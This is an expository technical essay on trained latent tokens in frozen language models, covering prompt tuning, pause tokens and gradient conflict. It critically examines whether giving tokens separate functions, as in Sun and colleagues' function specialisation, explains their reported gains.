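# Giving different latent tokens different functions in fine-tuning, and testing whether they perform them

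## What latent tokens are and why they might be given separate functions

A latent token is a trained vector that designers insert into a language model's input to help it compute. It doesn't represent a word. Some methods insert copies of a single vector wherever the model might need help. Others train several vectors and assign each a function, such as holding an instruction or marking the end of a reasoning step. The usual argument for separate vectors is that different functions would require conflicting changes to a single vector's values. The strength of this argument depends on how the vector enters the computation and how training changes it.

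### Tokens, embeddings and attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Latent Computation in Transformers with Latent Tokens*, call these verbal tokens to distinguish them from latent tokens. Each entry in the vocabulary has an embedding, a vector of numbers (often a thousand or more) that the model learned in its original training. The model replaces each token with its embedding and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for each position, called a hidden state. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Latent Space*, a survey of the field, describe this process as a path in which text leaves the verbal space of words, moves through a continuous latent space of hidden states, and returns as a probability for each possible next token.

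Nearly all of these models are transformers, which move information between positions by attention. Each layer computes three vectors from each hidden state, called the query, the key and the value. To update position t, the layer takes the dot product of t's query with the key of each available position, divides by the square root of the vectors' dimension, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. For example, scaled scores of 2 and 0 give weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure.

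In the models discussed here, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so a latent token can affect later positions but not earlier ones. It adds one term to the weighted sum at each later position. Because the weights still sum to 1, it also takes weight from the other terms, so a token that contributes nothing useful can do some harm.

### Training a vector while the model stays frozen

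Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a narrower set of examples. It ordinarily changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside its layers. With latent tokens, the weights can stay frozen while training changes only the inserted vectors, which contain far fewer numbers.

The procedure starts from a latent vector z with some initial values. The model processes a training example with z inserted and assigns a probability p to the correct next token. The loss is −log p, which is small when p is high. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing derivatives in a network, then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The gradient is the rate at which the loss would change as each number in z increased. The derivatives pass back through the frozen layers even though those layers do not change. The training program then moves z a small step against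 the gradient and takes the next example. Sun and colleagues count the loss only where the model predicts from a verbal token in the response, and ignore its predictions at the latent positions.

An early version of this idea is prompt tuning. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) put a short sequence of trainable vectors in front of the input and froze everything else. With five vectors, each task requires 20,480 trained numbers, compared with 11 billion for a separately tuned copy of their largest model. With their default of 100 vectors, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning of that model on a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, but it fell short on smaller models. They also tried to interpret the learned vectors by finding the nearest word embeddings. When they had initialised a vector with the name of an answer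 category, that name was usually still among the nearest words after training. They did not find the prompts otherwise interpretable, so we should not expect to identify a latent token's function by inspecting its numbers.

### Pause tokens

Prompt tuning gives every position in the prompt its own vector. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) instead appended 10 or 50 copies of a single learned "pause" embedding to the question and ignored the model's outputs until the last copy. They did this to give the model more computation before it answered. A transformer that has processed K tokens has K hidden vectors per layer to use in producing the next token, and ten pauses raise that to K + 10.

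They trained the model's weights along with the pause vector, and the results depended heavily on when pauses were introduced. A one-billion-parameter model trained with pauses in both pretraining and fine-tuning beat its standard counterpart on eight of nine tasks. Its exact-match score was 18 points higher on the question-answering set SQuAD, and its accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K was 8.5%, compared with 7.5%. Adding pauses only in fine-tuning produced fewer and smaller gains, and it lowered performance on GSM8K.

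The computational account has theoretical support. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute strictly more functions with pause tokens than without them. In the paper's experiments, two-layer transformers learned parity (whether a string contains an odd number of ones) with pause tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

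Extra positions can help even without trained vectors. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that inserting ordinary counting tokens between question and answer raised the open-weight model Kimi K2 from 27.3% to 35.6% on problems that require adding two facts. Fifty dots raised DeepSeek V3 from 21.1% to 24.1%. The same filler before the question gave no benefit. Since these tokens had no special training, a gain from inserted tokens need not come from anything stored in their vectors.

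Some of the benefit may also arise during training. In *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences, then on a second set with or without pause tokens. Both versions learned the new sequences equally well, but the loss on the old ones levelled off near 6 without pauses and near 1.5 with them. The pauses had protected earlier learning. This effect occurs only when fine-tuning changes the weights, because a frozen model's earlier learning can't be overwritten.

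Sun and colleagues treat prompt tuning and pause tokens as special cases of one scheme, with latent tokens at the start or end of the query. They also offer an option they call function specialisation, which uses different vectors at different places in the text so that the tokens "will not suffer from conflicting learning objectives".

### Why sharing might hurt

Suppose that training inserts the same vector z at n places. Treat the copies for a moment as separate variables, z₁ to zₙ. By the chain rule, the gradient for the shared vector is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

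dL/dz = ∂L/∂z₁ + ∂L/∂z₂ + … + ∂L/∂zₙ

Each update follows that total. Where the places agree, their contributions add up and z moves quickly. Where they disagree, the contributions cancel.

An example with a single number shows how sharing one vector between two uses can make both worse. Suppose one use has the loss (z − 1)², which is lowest at z = 1, and the other has the loss (z + 1)², which is lowest at z = −1. The gradients are 2(z − 1) and 2(z + 1), which add up to 4z, so training converges to z = 0. Each use then has a loss of 1, for a total of 2. The gradients at that point are −2 and +2, so a small move in either direction would help one use and hurt the other. If each use had its own z, one would settle at 1 and the other at −1, and the total loss would be 0.

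The compromise can be uneven. If the first use occurs three times as often, the total loss becomes 3(z − 1)² + (z + 1)², which is lowest at z = 0.5. The loss per occurrence is then 0.25 for the common use and 2.25 for the rare one. A shared vector moves towards the value that suits its most frequent function, so a rare function has most of the loss.

Real vectors have many numbers, so researchers measure disagreement by the angle between two gradients. The usual definition comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), a method for training one network on several tasks: two gradients conflict when the cosine of the angle between them,

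cos φ = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖),

is negative. A positive cosine means that a step for one task also helps the other, and a value near zero means that they hardly affect each other. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) adds a condition that is easy to overlook. Both gradients have to come from the same examples; otherwise the angle reflects differences in the data as well as differences between the tasks.

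The measure is also local, so a measurement early in training can miss a conflict that determines the end result. If training in the one-number example starts at z = 3, the two gradients are initially 4 and 8. They have the same sign, so there is no conflict until z falls below 1.

*Gradient Surgery* handles a conflict by removing from each gradient the component that points against the other. *Recon* (2023) finds the shared parameters with the most conflict and gives each task its own copy, an approach that function specialisation later took with tokens. In *Resolving Token-Space Gradient Conflicts*, Jeong and Yoon (2025) apply the idea to tokens in vision networks that perform several tasks at once. They compute each task's gradient with respect to the tokens inside the network. If the gradients conflict along directions that the existing tokens occupy, they rescale and shift those tokens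 for each task. If the conflict lies in directions that the tokens barely use, they add task-specific tokens. They report consistent gains with little overhead. They also found that splitting the network's parameters by task, as *Recon* does, led transformers to overfit, or fit their training examples at the expense of new ones.

### The case against a single embedding

*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (Vennam, Valente and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct statement of the problem for latent tokens in language models. It found that thinking tokens, which like pause tokens give the model extra steps before it answers, did little. On GSM8K, a one-billion-parameter Llama model scored 6.30% without thinking tokens, 4.51% with them, and 18.7% when trained on written-out reasoning. On two-digit multiplication, a small transformer scored 0% without thinking tokens, 7.32% with them, and 91.9% with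 written steps.

Their explanation is that one embedding serves in many unrelated contexts, each calling for a different change, so the summed gradient is mostly noise. To check this, they tracked the embedding through training. A single thinking token hardly moved from its initial values and accumulated the smallest gradient of all the tokens. When they introduced two tokens with distinct embeddings, both accumulated large gradients and clearly moved.

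That result fits the hypothesis, but it also fits other explanations. If the model ignored the token, the embedding would also stay where it started, because the gradient from each use would be near zero and there would be nothing to cancel. Distinguishing these two explanations requires measuring the size of the individual gradients or the spread of their directions. Vennam and colleagues propose measuring the spread but report no values. They also don't explain how they divided the uses between the two tokens or report the two-token model's accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that two embeddings can move when a single one did not, but it doesn't show whether they moved apart or whether the model got better at its tasks.

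Stronger evidence that two jobs can compete comes from ordinary transformers, where each hidden state both helps to predict the next token and stores information for later positions. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) split the gradient at each position into a part from the immediate prediction and a part from all later ones. They then built a model that inserts an extra "predict" token after every input token. The inserted token makes the prediction, which leaves the input token free to store context, and drops out of memory after a short window. Across five model sizes, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, the loss on held-out text fell by 0.042 to 0.068.

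The controls make the result persuasive. One variant kept the inserted tokens and the extra computation but had the predict token do both jobs. It improved on the standard model, but the separated version beat it by about 0.02 at every size. Another variant kept all the inserted tokens in memory and also did worse than the separated version, despite having twice the memory. Extra computation and extra memory therefore each explain part of the gain, and separation adds to it.

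This doesn't support using separate latent vectors, though, because every predict token in the model is a copy of the same learned vector. The difference in function comes from the attention mask, which determines which positions can attend to which, and from where the loss applies.

### Conflict does not always mean harm

Research on multi-task training gives a further reason for caution. *ForkMerge* (2023) compared the cosine between task gradients with the effect of training two tasks together and found no strong correlation. Some of the worst interference occurred when the gradients agreed closely. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients in each pass through the data and found that the count did not track performance either. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites large studies in which plain training matched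 specialised conflict-removing methods when the task weights were tuned properly.

Those comparisons are correlations. In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) added an intervention. They trained small transformers in 63 configurations, both to draw coloured grids from descriptions and to answer questions about them. The correlation between gradient conflict early in training and the final combined score was −0.20, with a confidence interval that includes zero. A layer-by-layer analysis found an exception in one of six blocks, where the correlation was −0.36. Gradually suppressing the conflict while holding everything else fixed did not improve the balance between the two tasks.

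The setting is tiny and artificial, and all of these results concern weights that tasks share, which are far more numerous than the values of one latent vector. A single vector in front of a frozen model has fewer ways to accommodate conflicting tasks than a large network does, so conflict could plausibly do more harm there. But that harm still has to be demonstrated, and a negative cosine is not enough to demonstrate it.

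### One vector can perform several functions

In the worked example the loss depends only on z, but in a transformer it also depends on the surrounding text. Copies of a shared vector are identical when they enter the first layer, except for any position information. Each copy then attends to the tokens before it, and their hidden states diverge.

A single vector can serve separate functions if the context supplies the difference between them. Suppose the example is changed so that the context multiplies the vector by 1 in one place and by −1 in the other, while the required outputs are still 1 and −1. The losses become (z − 1)² and (−z + 1)², which are the same function, so their gradients are equal for every z. Both losses are zero at z = 1, where the same vector produces the two opposite outputs.

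Some working systems rely on identical starting vectors leading to different predictions. *Almost Free State Prediction Separation* (Langford, Godey and colleagues, 2026) starts the next-token prediction at every position of a text from the same learned vector, which then takes in information from the context through attention. In a billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss from 2.8957 to 2.8673 on the same amount of text, but training took 1.57 times as long. *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025) inserts tokens that predict one, two or more places ahead. These tokens share a single embedding by default, and each one's position number determines how far ahead it predicts. Work on diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions in varying orders, uses "latent tokens" in another sense, for masked positions that the model predicts but does not yet write out. These tokens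 also share one embedding and differ only in position, according to *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

*Efficient Document Parsing via Parallel Token Prediction* (2026), which presents a method for predicting several tokens of a document at once, directly compares one shared embedding with a distinct embedding for each position. The shared embedding did marginally better. However, the positions had very similar functions (predicting the next token, the one after it, and so on), so the result is only limited evidence about tokens with unrelated functions.

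The point is also weaker when the model is frozen. Langford and colleagues train the model's weights together with the shared vector, so the model can learn to treat the vector differently in different contexts. A frozen model has only the sensitivity to context that it acquired in pretraining. If separate vectors help at all, they are likely to help in light fine-tuning of a frozen model.

### Separate vectors start with an advantage

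Two separate vectors can always take the same values as one shared vector, so the lowest training loss they can reach is never higher than the shared vector's, whatever the functions are (min L(z₁, z₂) ≤ min L(z, z)). An actual training run may not reach that minimum, but the comparison still favours separate vectors because they have more adjustable parameters.

Separate vectors can reach a lower training loss than a shared one even when their functions are identical. Suppose a function has its true optimum at z = 1, but chance variation puts the optimum at 0.9 in one half of the training examples and at 1.1 in the other. A shared vector settles at 1, with a total loss of 0.02, while separate vectors for the two halves reach 0. On new examples the shared vector does better, because it is exactly right and each separate vector is off by 0.1.

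When training of the shared vector converges, the gradients from its different uses would even conflict by the standard definition, which is a negative cosine between them. They must sum to zero at that point, so unless all of them are zero, some point against others. This is true however the uses are divided, even at random. A lower training loss, with or without a negative cosine, does not establish that two functions need different vectors. Better performance on new examples than a baseline with as many trained vectors would be much more convincing.

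### Three claims about a token's function

When a method has a "memory token" and a "reasoning token", the names may imply any of three claims. The weakest is that the designers trained the tokens separately, giving each its own vector and its own place, label or training target. Anyone can confirm this from the code. It establishes each token's assigned role, meaning the function the designers intended it to have.

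A stronger claim is that the tokens carry different information, meaning that particular facts about the input can be recovered from one token's hidden state but not from the other's. A difference between their vectors doesn't establish this, because vectors that start from different random values will differ after training anyway.

The strongest claim is that the model uses the tokens differently, so that changing one of them disturbs one function more than another. This would be a measured role. A token can carry information that the model doesn't use, so showing that the model uses it takes separate evidence. In their work on pauses, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned on arithmetic problems and then tried to recover the answer to each reasoning step from the hidden state at the full stop that ends it. They succeeded 28.2% of the time if training had placed a pause after the full stop, and 13.3%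 if it had not. This measurement doesn't show whether the model used the answer when it wrote the next step.

Five tests recur in the literature. A probe is a small model trained to recover a particular piece of information from a token's hidden state. An attention map shows how much weight each position gives to every other. Ablation removes a token, or replaces it with an uninformative value, to see what fails. A swap exchanges two tokens' learned vectors or their positions in the sequence. Activation patching copies a token's hidden state from the run on one input into the run on another, to see whether the output changes accordingly.

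In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) applied most of these to a transformer with separate sets of layers for storing context and for predicting. Kim tested attention heads, the parallel attention operations within a layer, but the same reasoning applies to tokens. Attention maps suggested that certain storage heads recorded which token came just before each position, and that prediction heads searched those records. Ablating the storage heads hurt the retrieval of earlier material more than it hurt other predictions. Restoring a single head after corrupting the context recovered part of the lost signal. Probes could recover the previous token from the last storage layer but not from the later prediction layers.

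## Separate tokens for separate places in a text

In May 2025, Sun and colleagues published a method that assigns functions to latent tokens by their place in the text, such as the start of the question or the point before each comma. The model's weights stay frozen, so any gain must come from the tokens' vectors and positions. The results show large gains from inserting tokens throughout a text, but much weaker support for the claim that separate vectors help because the functions conflict.

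### Where the tokens go

An insertion rule applies to both the user's query and the model's response. Sun and colleagues use two baselines, prompt tuning with m latent tokens at the start of the query (Start_m) and m latent tokens at its end (End_m). Their own rules insert tokens repeatedly. Comma_2 puts two latent tokens before every comma, and 8_4 adds four latent tokens for every eight verbal tokens. Each insertion reuses the same vectors, so 8_4 trains four vectors however long the text is.

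Function specialisation (FS) gives a separate group of vectors to each of four parts of the text: the start, middle and end of the query, and the response. With FS, the 8_4 rule trains 16 vectors instead of four but still inserts about as many tokens.

The rule also applies while the model writes. Suppose the model has just written "67" and picks a comma as the next token. The program that runs the model processes a latent token before the comma, and the model then predicts what follows the comma. The latent token comes too late to affect the choice of the comma, but it can affect every choice after that.

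### Position numbers and the loss

Each token has a position number, which enters its query and key so that attention can depend on how far apart two tokens are. Inserting latent tokens can shift these numbers. If two latent tokens take the numbers 12 and 13, the comma that would have been number 12 becomes number 14, and every later token also moves up by two. Two words that were 100 places apart end up 140 apart if there are twenty such insertions between them. Sun and colleagues avoid this by giving the latent tokens the same number as the verbal token that follows them, so all three are number 12. Distances between verbal tokens stay the same, and each attention sum differs from the original model's only by the terms that the latent tokens add.

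On a task called Generation, Comma_2 produced an average of 38.18 equations with frozen numbering and 1.34 with ordinary numbering. This large drop occurred only when the latent tokens came before the verbal token. In a variant that puts them after it, the two schemes scored 41.83 and 41.18. On the harder setting of a second task, Summation, ordinary numbering hardly changed the average (71.94%, against 72.40% with frozen numbering) but raised the standard deviation over three random seeds from 5.31 to 20.29 points. Frozen numbering looks most useful as protection against bad training runs.

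The loss excludes predictions at the latent positions, so a latent vector gets its gradient only through its effect on later verbal tokens. There is no training target for storing an instruction in one vector or tracking progress in another. Under FS, the assigned roles come entirely from where the designers chose to place the tokens.

### Generation and Summation

Sun and colleagues tested the method on three artificial tasks, using the one-billion-parameter model Llama-3.2-1B and 4,096 training examples per task. Each task includes out-of-distribution tests, in which the input or output is longer than in training. Only one task uses FS, so the other two show what repeated insertion achieves without it.

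In Generation, the model writes a long series of equations, and the score is a number of equations. At the two longest settings, 50 and 60, Comma_2 scored 38.18 and 40.46, while the better baseline, which has 23 tokens at the end of the query, scored 27.49 and 27.53.

In Summation, the query lists variables with values from 10 to 29 and asks for the sum of two of them, for example Var1+Var2. The main difficulty is finding the right entries, since the arithmetic is easy. Training lists had 5 to 14 variables. On lists of roughly 30 to 50, Comma_2 answered 93.82% correctly, compared with 53.32% for 20 start tokens. On lists of roughly 50 to 70, Comma_2 scored 72.40% and the start tokens scored 27.86%. Inserting two tokens after a fixed number of verbal tokens, whatever the punctuation, also worked well.

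Sun and colleagues gave the baselines 23 and 20 tokens to match the average number that Comma_2 inserts during training, because they wanted to rule out the possibility that the gain came only from extra computation. The baselines also train a distinct vector for every token, so the one with 20 start tokens has ten times as many trained parameters as Comma_2 and still does worse. However, the token counts don't match on the long tests. For a list of 60 variables, Comma_2 inserts about 120 latent tokens, while the baseline still has 20.

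That difference may explain much of the result. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) analyses a relative of prompt tuning that puts trained vectors at the start of every layer's input, and concludes that these vectors lose influence as the input grows longer. For example, suppose that each variable takes five verbal tokens and that every token gets the same attention score. Two start tokens then receive 3.8% of the attention (2/52) in a list of ten variables and 0.7% (2/302) in a list of 60. If two latent tokens come before each comma instead, the latent tokens together receive 29% (2/7) in both lists. Real scores are not equal, but only the repeated tokens increase in number as the text gets longer.

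Sun and colleagues offer another explanation, which they leave for later work: the latent tokens act as "anchors" that help the model locate the information it needs. Landmark Attention, a 2023 method, is a precedent for this idea. According to *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens* (2025), it uses inserted tokens as learnable keys for retrieving blocks of context. Neither explanation requires different vectors for different functions.

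### Repetition

The third task is the main evidence for FS. The query asks the model to repeat an equation n times and already includes s₁ copies, so the model has to write s₂ = n − s₁ more and stop. For example, if the query is "Please repeat the following equation 6 times:" followed by two copies of 48+19=67, each with a comma after it, the correct response is four more copies. The two numbers on the left side of the equation are random integers from 1 to 100, and s₁ is a random number from 1 to 5.

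Copying the equation is easy, since it is in the query. The model's difficulty is knowing when to stop, which requires comparing the requested total with the number of copies so far. Training covered only one to five further copies, while the tests went up to ten. The base model can't do the task without fine-tuning. After training, accuracy was 100% for one to five further copies and fell steeply beyond that. Sun and colleagues checked the incorrect responses and found that every one had the wrong number of copies.

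The specialised version, Comma_1 with FS, trains two vectors. One goes at the start of the query, and the other goes before every comma in the query and the response. When the correct response had eight further copies, this version was right 77.59% of the time, against 48.47% for seven start tokens and 29.80% for seven end tokens. With nine further copies, the scores were 64.90%, 29.95% and 12.47%. Sun and colleagues also report a 220% relative improvement over the best baseline in an extreme case. That is 3.2 times the baseline's accuracy, a ratio that is easier to reach when the baseline is close to zero.

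Some test queries ask for a total that occurred in training, where the requested total n never exceeds 10 because both s₁ and s₂ stop at 5. With eight further copies, n runs from 9 to 13, so two-fifths of the queries ask for a total seen in training if s₁ is evenly distributed. With nine further copies, one-fifth do. The specialised version's accuracy is well above both fractions, so it must also succeed on many queries with totals absent from training. The start tokens' accuracy, at 48% and 30%, is closer to these fractions, but only a breakdown of the scores by n would show whether the baselines succeed mainly on totals seen in training.

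The specialised version has two trained vectors and the baselines have seven, so extra parameters can't explain its advantage here, but the placement of its tokens could. A training text contains on average three copies of the equation in the query and three in the response, which gives the specialised version six latent tokens before commas and one at the start. The baselines have seven tokens to match this average. With nine copies in the response, the specialised version's average rises to 13, while the baselines still have seven. Each new copy also adds a latent token next to the point where the model either stops or continues.

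For Repetition, Sun and colleagues compare the specialised version only with tokens at the start or end of the query. To isolate the effect of FS, they would need to compare it with a version that has the same insertions but no specialisation, or one that puts both vectors before every comma. They used the second kind, Comma_2, in the other two tasks. In Summation, it beat the start tokens by 40.5 and 44.5 points without any specialisation, which is more than the specialised version's advantages of 29.1 and 35.0 points in Repetition. Repeated insertion alone might therefore account for all of the gain in Repetition, although the tasks are too different for the comparison to prove it.

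Later work on pause tokens also found that placement matters when every token is the same. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B with the same number of identical pause tokens in different places. The average score on five mathematics tests was 51.38 without pauses and 53.85 with pauses at the boundaries between reasoning steps. It was lower with pauses between question and answer (50.53), at random points (49.71), or before words that the model found unlikely (46.36). Pauses at the boundaries between steps also gave the best score for code, 67.70, compared with 65.17 without pauses.

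The 7.5-point range in mathematics is large for a change of position alone, but its upper end is less reliable because it depends mostly on one small test set. Boundary pauses beat ordinary fine-tuning by 2.47 points, and 2 of those points come from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the method solved four more. The lower end is more reliable, because accuracy on the much larger GSM8K set fell from 82.41% to 68.01% when pauses preceded unlikely words. Kim and colleagues didn't try separate vectors, so their experiment tests placement but not FS. The evidence for FS in Repetition comes from one small model and three seeds.

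### More vectors or separate functions

Sun and colleagues support their argument about conflicting objectives with results on three standard benchmarks, WikiSplit, NarrativeQA and GSM8K. In WikiSplit, the model splits a sentence into simpler ones, and BLEU measures how many short word sequences match a reference answer. In NarrativeQA, the model answers questions about stories, and Rouge-L measures the longest sequence of words shared with a reference answer. The researchers ran each method on Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds.

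The 8_4 rule requires about the same computation with and without FS, and usually scores higher with it. From this they infer that shared tokens "may have to learn conflicting objectives". But FS also raises the number of trained vectors from four to sixteen. The scores below show the effect of the same increase on prompt tuning. They are out of 100, with standard deviations over three seeds.

| | Start_4 | Start_16 | 8_4 | 8_1 with FS | 8_4 with FS |
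|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors trained | 4 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | | | |
| WikiSplit | 71.24 ± 0.79 | 76.05 ± 0.28 | 72.00 ± 0.46 | 71.78 ± 0.70 | 76.19 ± 0.49 |
| NarrativeQA | 62.66 ± 2.01 | 65.57 ± 0.78 | 63.12 ± 0.56 | 63.89 ± 0.84 | 65.97 ± 1.38 |
| GSM8K | 10.67 ± 0.46 | 13.52 ± 0.86 | 11.14 ± 0.27 | 12.46 ± 0.37 | 13.95 ± 0.33 |
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | | |
| WikiSplit | 78.24 ± 1.37 | 80.01 ± 1.16 | 77.20 ± 1.05 | 78.55 ± 0.56 | 78.13 ± 2.57 |
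| NarrativeQA | 75.57 ± 0.33 | 76.65 ± 0.99 | 76.72 ± 0.46 | 76.06 ± 0.86 | 76.42 ± 1.03 |
| GSM8K | 52.16 ± 0.55 | 54.36 ± 0.80 | 53.73 ± 1.67 | 52.57 ± 1.48 | 55.30 ± 1.89 |

8_4 with FS outperforms 8_4 in five of the six comparisons when both use equal insertions. On the smaller model, the gains are 4.19, 2.85 and 2.81 points, and the gains on WikiSplit and GSM8K are several times the spread between seeds. On the larger model, the changes are +0.93, −0.30 and +1.57 points, all within the spread between seeds.

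Going from four start tokens to sixteen raises the scores by 4.81, 2.91 and 2.85 points on the smaller model and by 1.77, 1.08 and 2.20 on the larger. So ordinary prompt tuning gains at least as much from the extra vectors as the specialised method does, although all its tokens are in one place and have no separate functions. The one uncertain case is WikiSplit with the larger model, where Sun and colleagues give 8_4 with FS a score of 78.13 in their main results but 79.61 in a separate comparison with pause tokens. With the higher score, the gain from FS would be 2.41 points, more than prompt tuning's 1.77.

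Prompt tuning is an imperfect control because sixteen start tokens add twelve positions as well as twelve vectors, while FS adds only vectors. Some of prompt tuning's gain could therefore come from the positions. Even so, its scores make it hard to attribute any benefit to FS beyond that of having more vectors. With sixteen vectors each, 8_4 with FS beats Start_16 in four of six comparisons, by at most one point. Two sparser specialised versions, which insert four tokens for every 32 or 64 verbal tokens, beat Start_16 in three and two comparisons respectively.

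Two versions have four vectors each, so they can be compared with equal parameters. 8_1 with FS uses a different vector at each of its four places, while 8_4 inserts the same four vectors together at every place. The specialised version, 8_1 with FS, scores higher in three of six comparisons (NarrativeQA and GSM8K on the smaller model, and WikiSplit on the larger). Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between seeds. The clearest is on GSM8K with the smaller model, where the specialised version scores 12.46% and 8_4 scores 11.14%, a difference of about 17 correct answers on the 1,319 test questions. All three seeds were tested on the same questions, so the spread between them doesn't include chance variation from the choice of test questions.

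If conflict between functions substantially hurt performance, the specialised version should score higher more often than it does. The comparison slightly understates its merits, though, because the specialised version reaches similar scores with about a quarter as many inserted tokens as 8_4, and every inserted token takes time and memory.

Sun and colleagues mention a second pair with similar amounts of computation. The 8_1 rule without FS inserts one token for every eight verbal tokens, and the 32_4 rule with FS inserts four for every 32. On the smaller model, 32_4 with FS scores 76.47 against 65.86 on WikiSplit, and 14.25% against 9.60% on GSM8K. But it also trains sixteen vectors, while 8_1 without FS trains one. Going from Start_1 to Start_16 raises the same two scores by nearly as much, 10.57 and 4.19 points compared with 10.61 and 4.65 for this pair.

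The results favour specialisation more at the smallest step, from 8_1 to 8_1 with FS. This step adds three vectors, and in four of six comparisons it improves scores more than adding three vectors to prompt tuning does. On GSM8K with the smaller model, it gains 2.86 points, against 1.34 for the step from Start_1 to Start_4. On NarrativeQA with the same model, however, prompt tuning gains twice as much. The benchmark results are compatible with a modest benefit from FS in some settings, but they don't show that conflicting objectives cause it.

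None of these runs measures a conflict between gradients, and none matches both the number of insertions and the number of vectors. The comparisons with pause tokens don't isolate the effect of specialisation either. On the smaller model, 8_4 with FS scored 76.19 on WikiSplit and 65.97 on NarrativeQA, while sixteen pause tokens with the same number of trained parameters scored 69.75 and 50.90. But all the pause tokens stood at the end of the query, and tokens placed there do badly even when specialisation isn't involved. End_16 scored 52.95 on NarrativeQA, compared with 65.57 for Start_16.

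### What a token at the start can hold

For Repetition, Sun and colleagues suggest that "one latent token may memorize the instruction" while others track the current state of the response. The start token can't store the requested count, though it seems the natural candidate, because attention runs only backwards and at most a marker that opens the text comes before it. At every layer, its hidden state is therefore the same whether the instruction asks for three copies or nine, so no probe could recover the number from it.

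The start vector could instead hold the part of the task that never changes, such as a rule to copy the equation and stop when the total is right. This is how prompt tuning works. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) proves that in a suitably built transformer, a single trained vector can select any mapping from a user's token to a one-token reply. The vector then works like a program that takes the user's text as input, and the count still has to come from that text.

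Petrov and colleagues built that transformer for the purpose, and they reach a stricter conclusion about models whose weights are already fixed. Let oᵢ be the output of attention at position i without the start token, v₀ the start token's value, and αᵢ the share of attention that it receives. With the start token present, the output becomes

oᵢ′ = αᵢ v₀ + (1 − αᵢ) oᵢ

The start token adds its own value and scales down everything else by the same factor. If two words had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the start token takes a share of 0.2, they now have 0.48 and 0.32. Their ratio is still 1.5, so the start token can't make position i attend more to the second word than to the first. Petrov and colleagues conclude that such vectors can bring out or combine skills from pretraining but can't teach a task that needs new patterns of attention.

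*PrefixMemory-Tuning* disputes part of this account, reporting that trained prefixes changed attention patterns considerably in its experiments. The share αᵢ also depends on the query at position i, so the added term can be strong at one position and weak at another. The two views are easier to reconcile in a model with many layers. The start token does not change the ratios within the first layer, but it changes that layer's output hidden states, from which the next layer computes its queries and keys. The start token can therefore change how later layers attend to the number in the instruction, even though it has no access to that number.

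The start token could also serve as a fixed reference point. Attention scores depend partly on position, so the score between a later token and the start token can vary with the distance between them. In Repetition, this distance grows steadily with each copy of the equation, which makes it a rough measure of progress. The model wouldn't strictly need a latent token for this, because the opening marker could do the same job.

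If the start vector brings out an existing skill, counting down to a target is a plausible one. In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) studied how Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct writes a sentence with a given number of words and a given last word. They used activation patching on pairs of prompts that differed only in the requested length. They copied the hidden state of "-word", the token just after the number, from the prompt with the shorter length into the run on the other prompt, and checked whether the model was now ready to end the sentence early.

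Copying that state had a strong effect from about the fourth layer until the eighteenth, and almost none afterwards. Three attention heads in layer 18 read the stored length, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears its end. The model therefore stores the requested length right after the number, where later positions can access it directly.

The model can also infer a length that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave it two random strings of equal length and the beginning of a third. They replaced the hidden states at the closing marks of the first two with states from prompts with shorter strings. When the original strings had 30 to 50 characters and the replacement states came from strings of 10 to 24, the model mostly predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length.

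Repetition has similar elements: a number followed by "times", and a series of identical items that each end in a comma. By analogy, the model would store the count just after the number, and the latent tokens at the commas would be well placed to use it. These tokens come after the instruction, so their states can contain both the requested total and the number of copies so far. They all start from the same vector, but the text before each one differs. If any latent token stores the count, it is one of these. The analogy is limited because Llama-3.2-1B is far smaller than the model that Dunefsky and colleagues examined and may not have the same heads.

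### What the attention maps show

Sun and colleagues support their account of Repetition with a map of attention weights. In the last layer, the final comma and the latent token before it attend more strongly to the instruction than to other tokens. At the final comma, the model has to either write another copy or end the response. They call the pattern preliminary evidence that the latent tokens may have learned to recognise a signal to stop. The pattern also fits the argument about the start token, because the tokens at the end of the text attend to the instruction itself.

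However, half of the pattern, the latent token's attention in the last layer, can't have affected the response. Later positions can use what a latent token gathers in one layer only by attending to it in the next, and no layer follows the last. The program also ignores the latent token's own prediction. The comma's attention in the last layer does matter, because the model predicts the next token from the comma. But the comma is a verbal token, and it might attend to the instruction in the same way without a latent token beside it.

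A latent token could still influence the decision through earlier layers, where it can attend to the instruction and pass the result to the comma. Sun and colleagues also mention attention to the start token in their main discussion. An attention weight alone wouldn't show that either token contributed to the count, because a position can attend to a token whose value doesn't affect the prediction.

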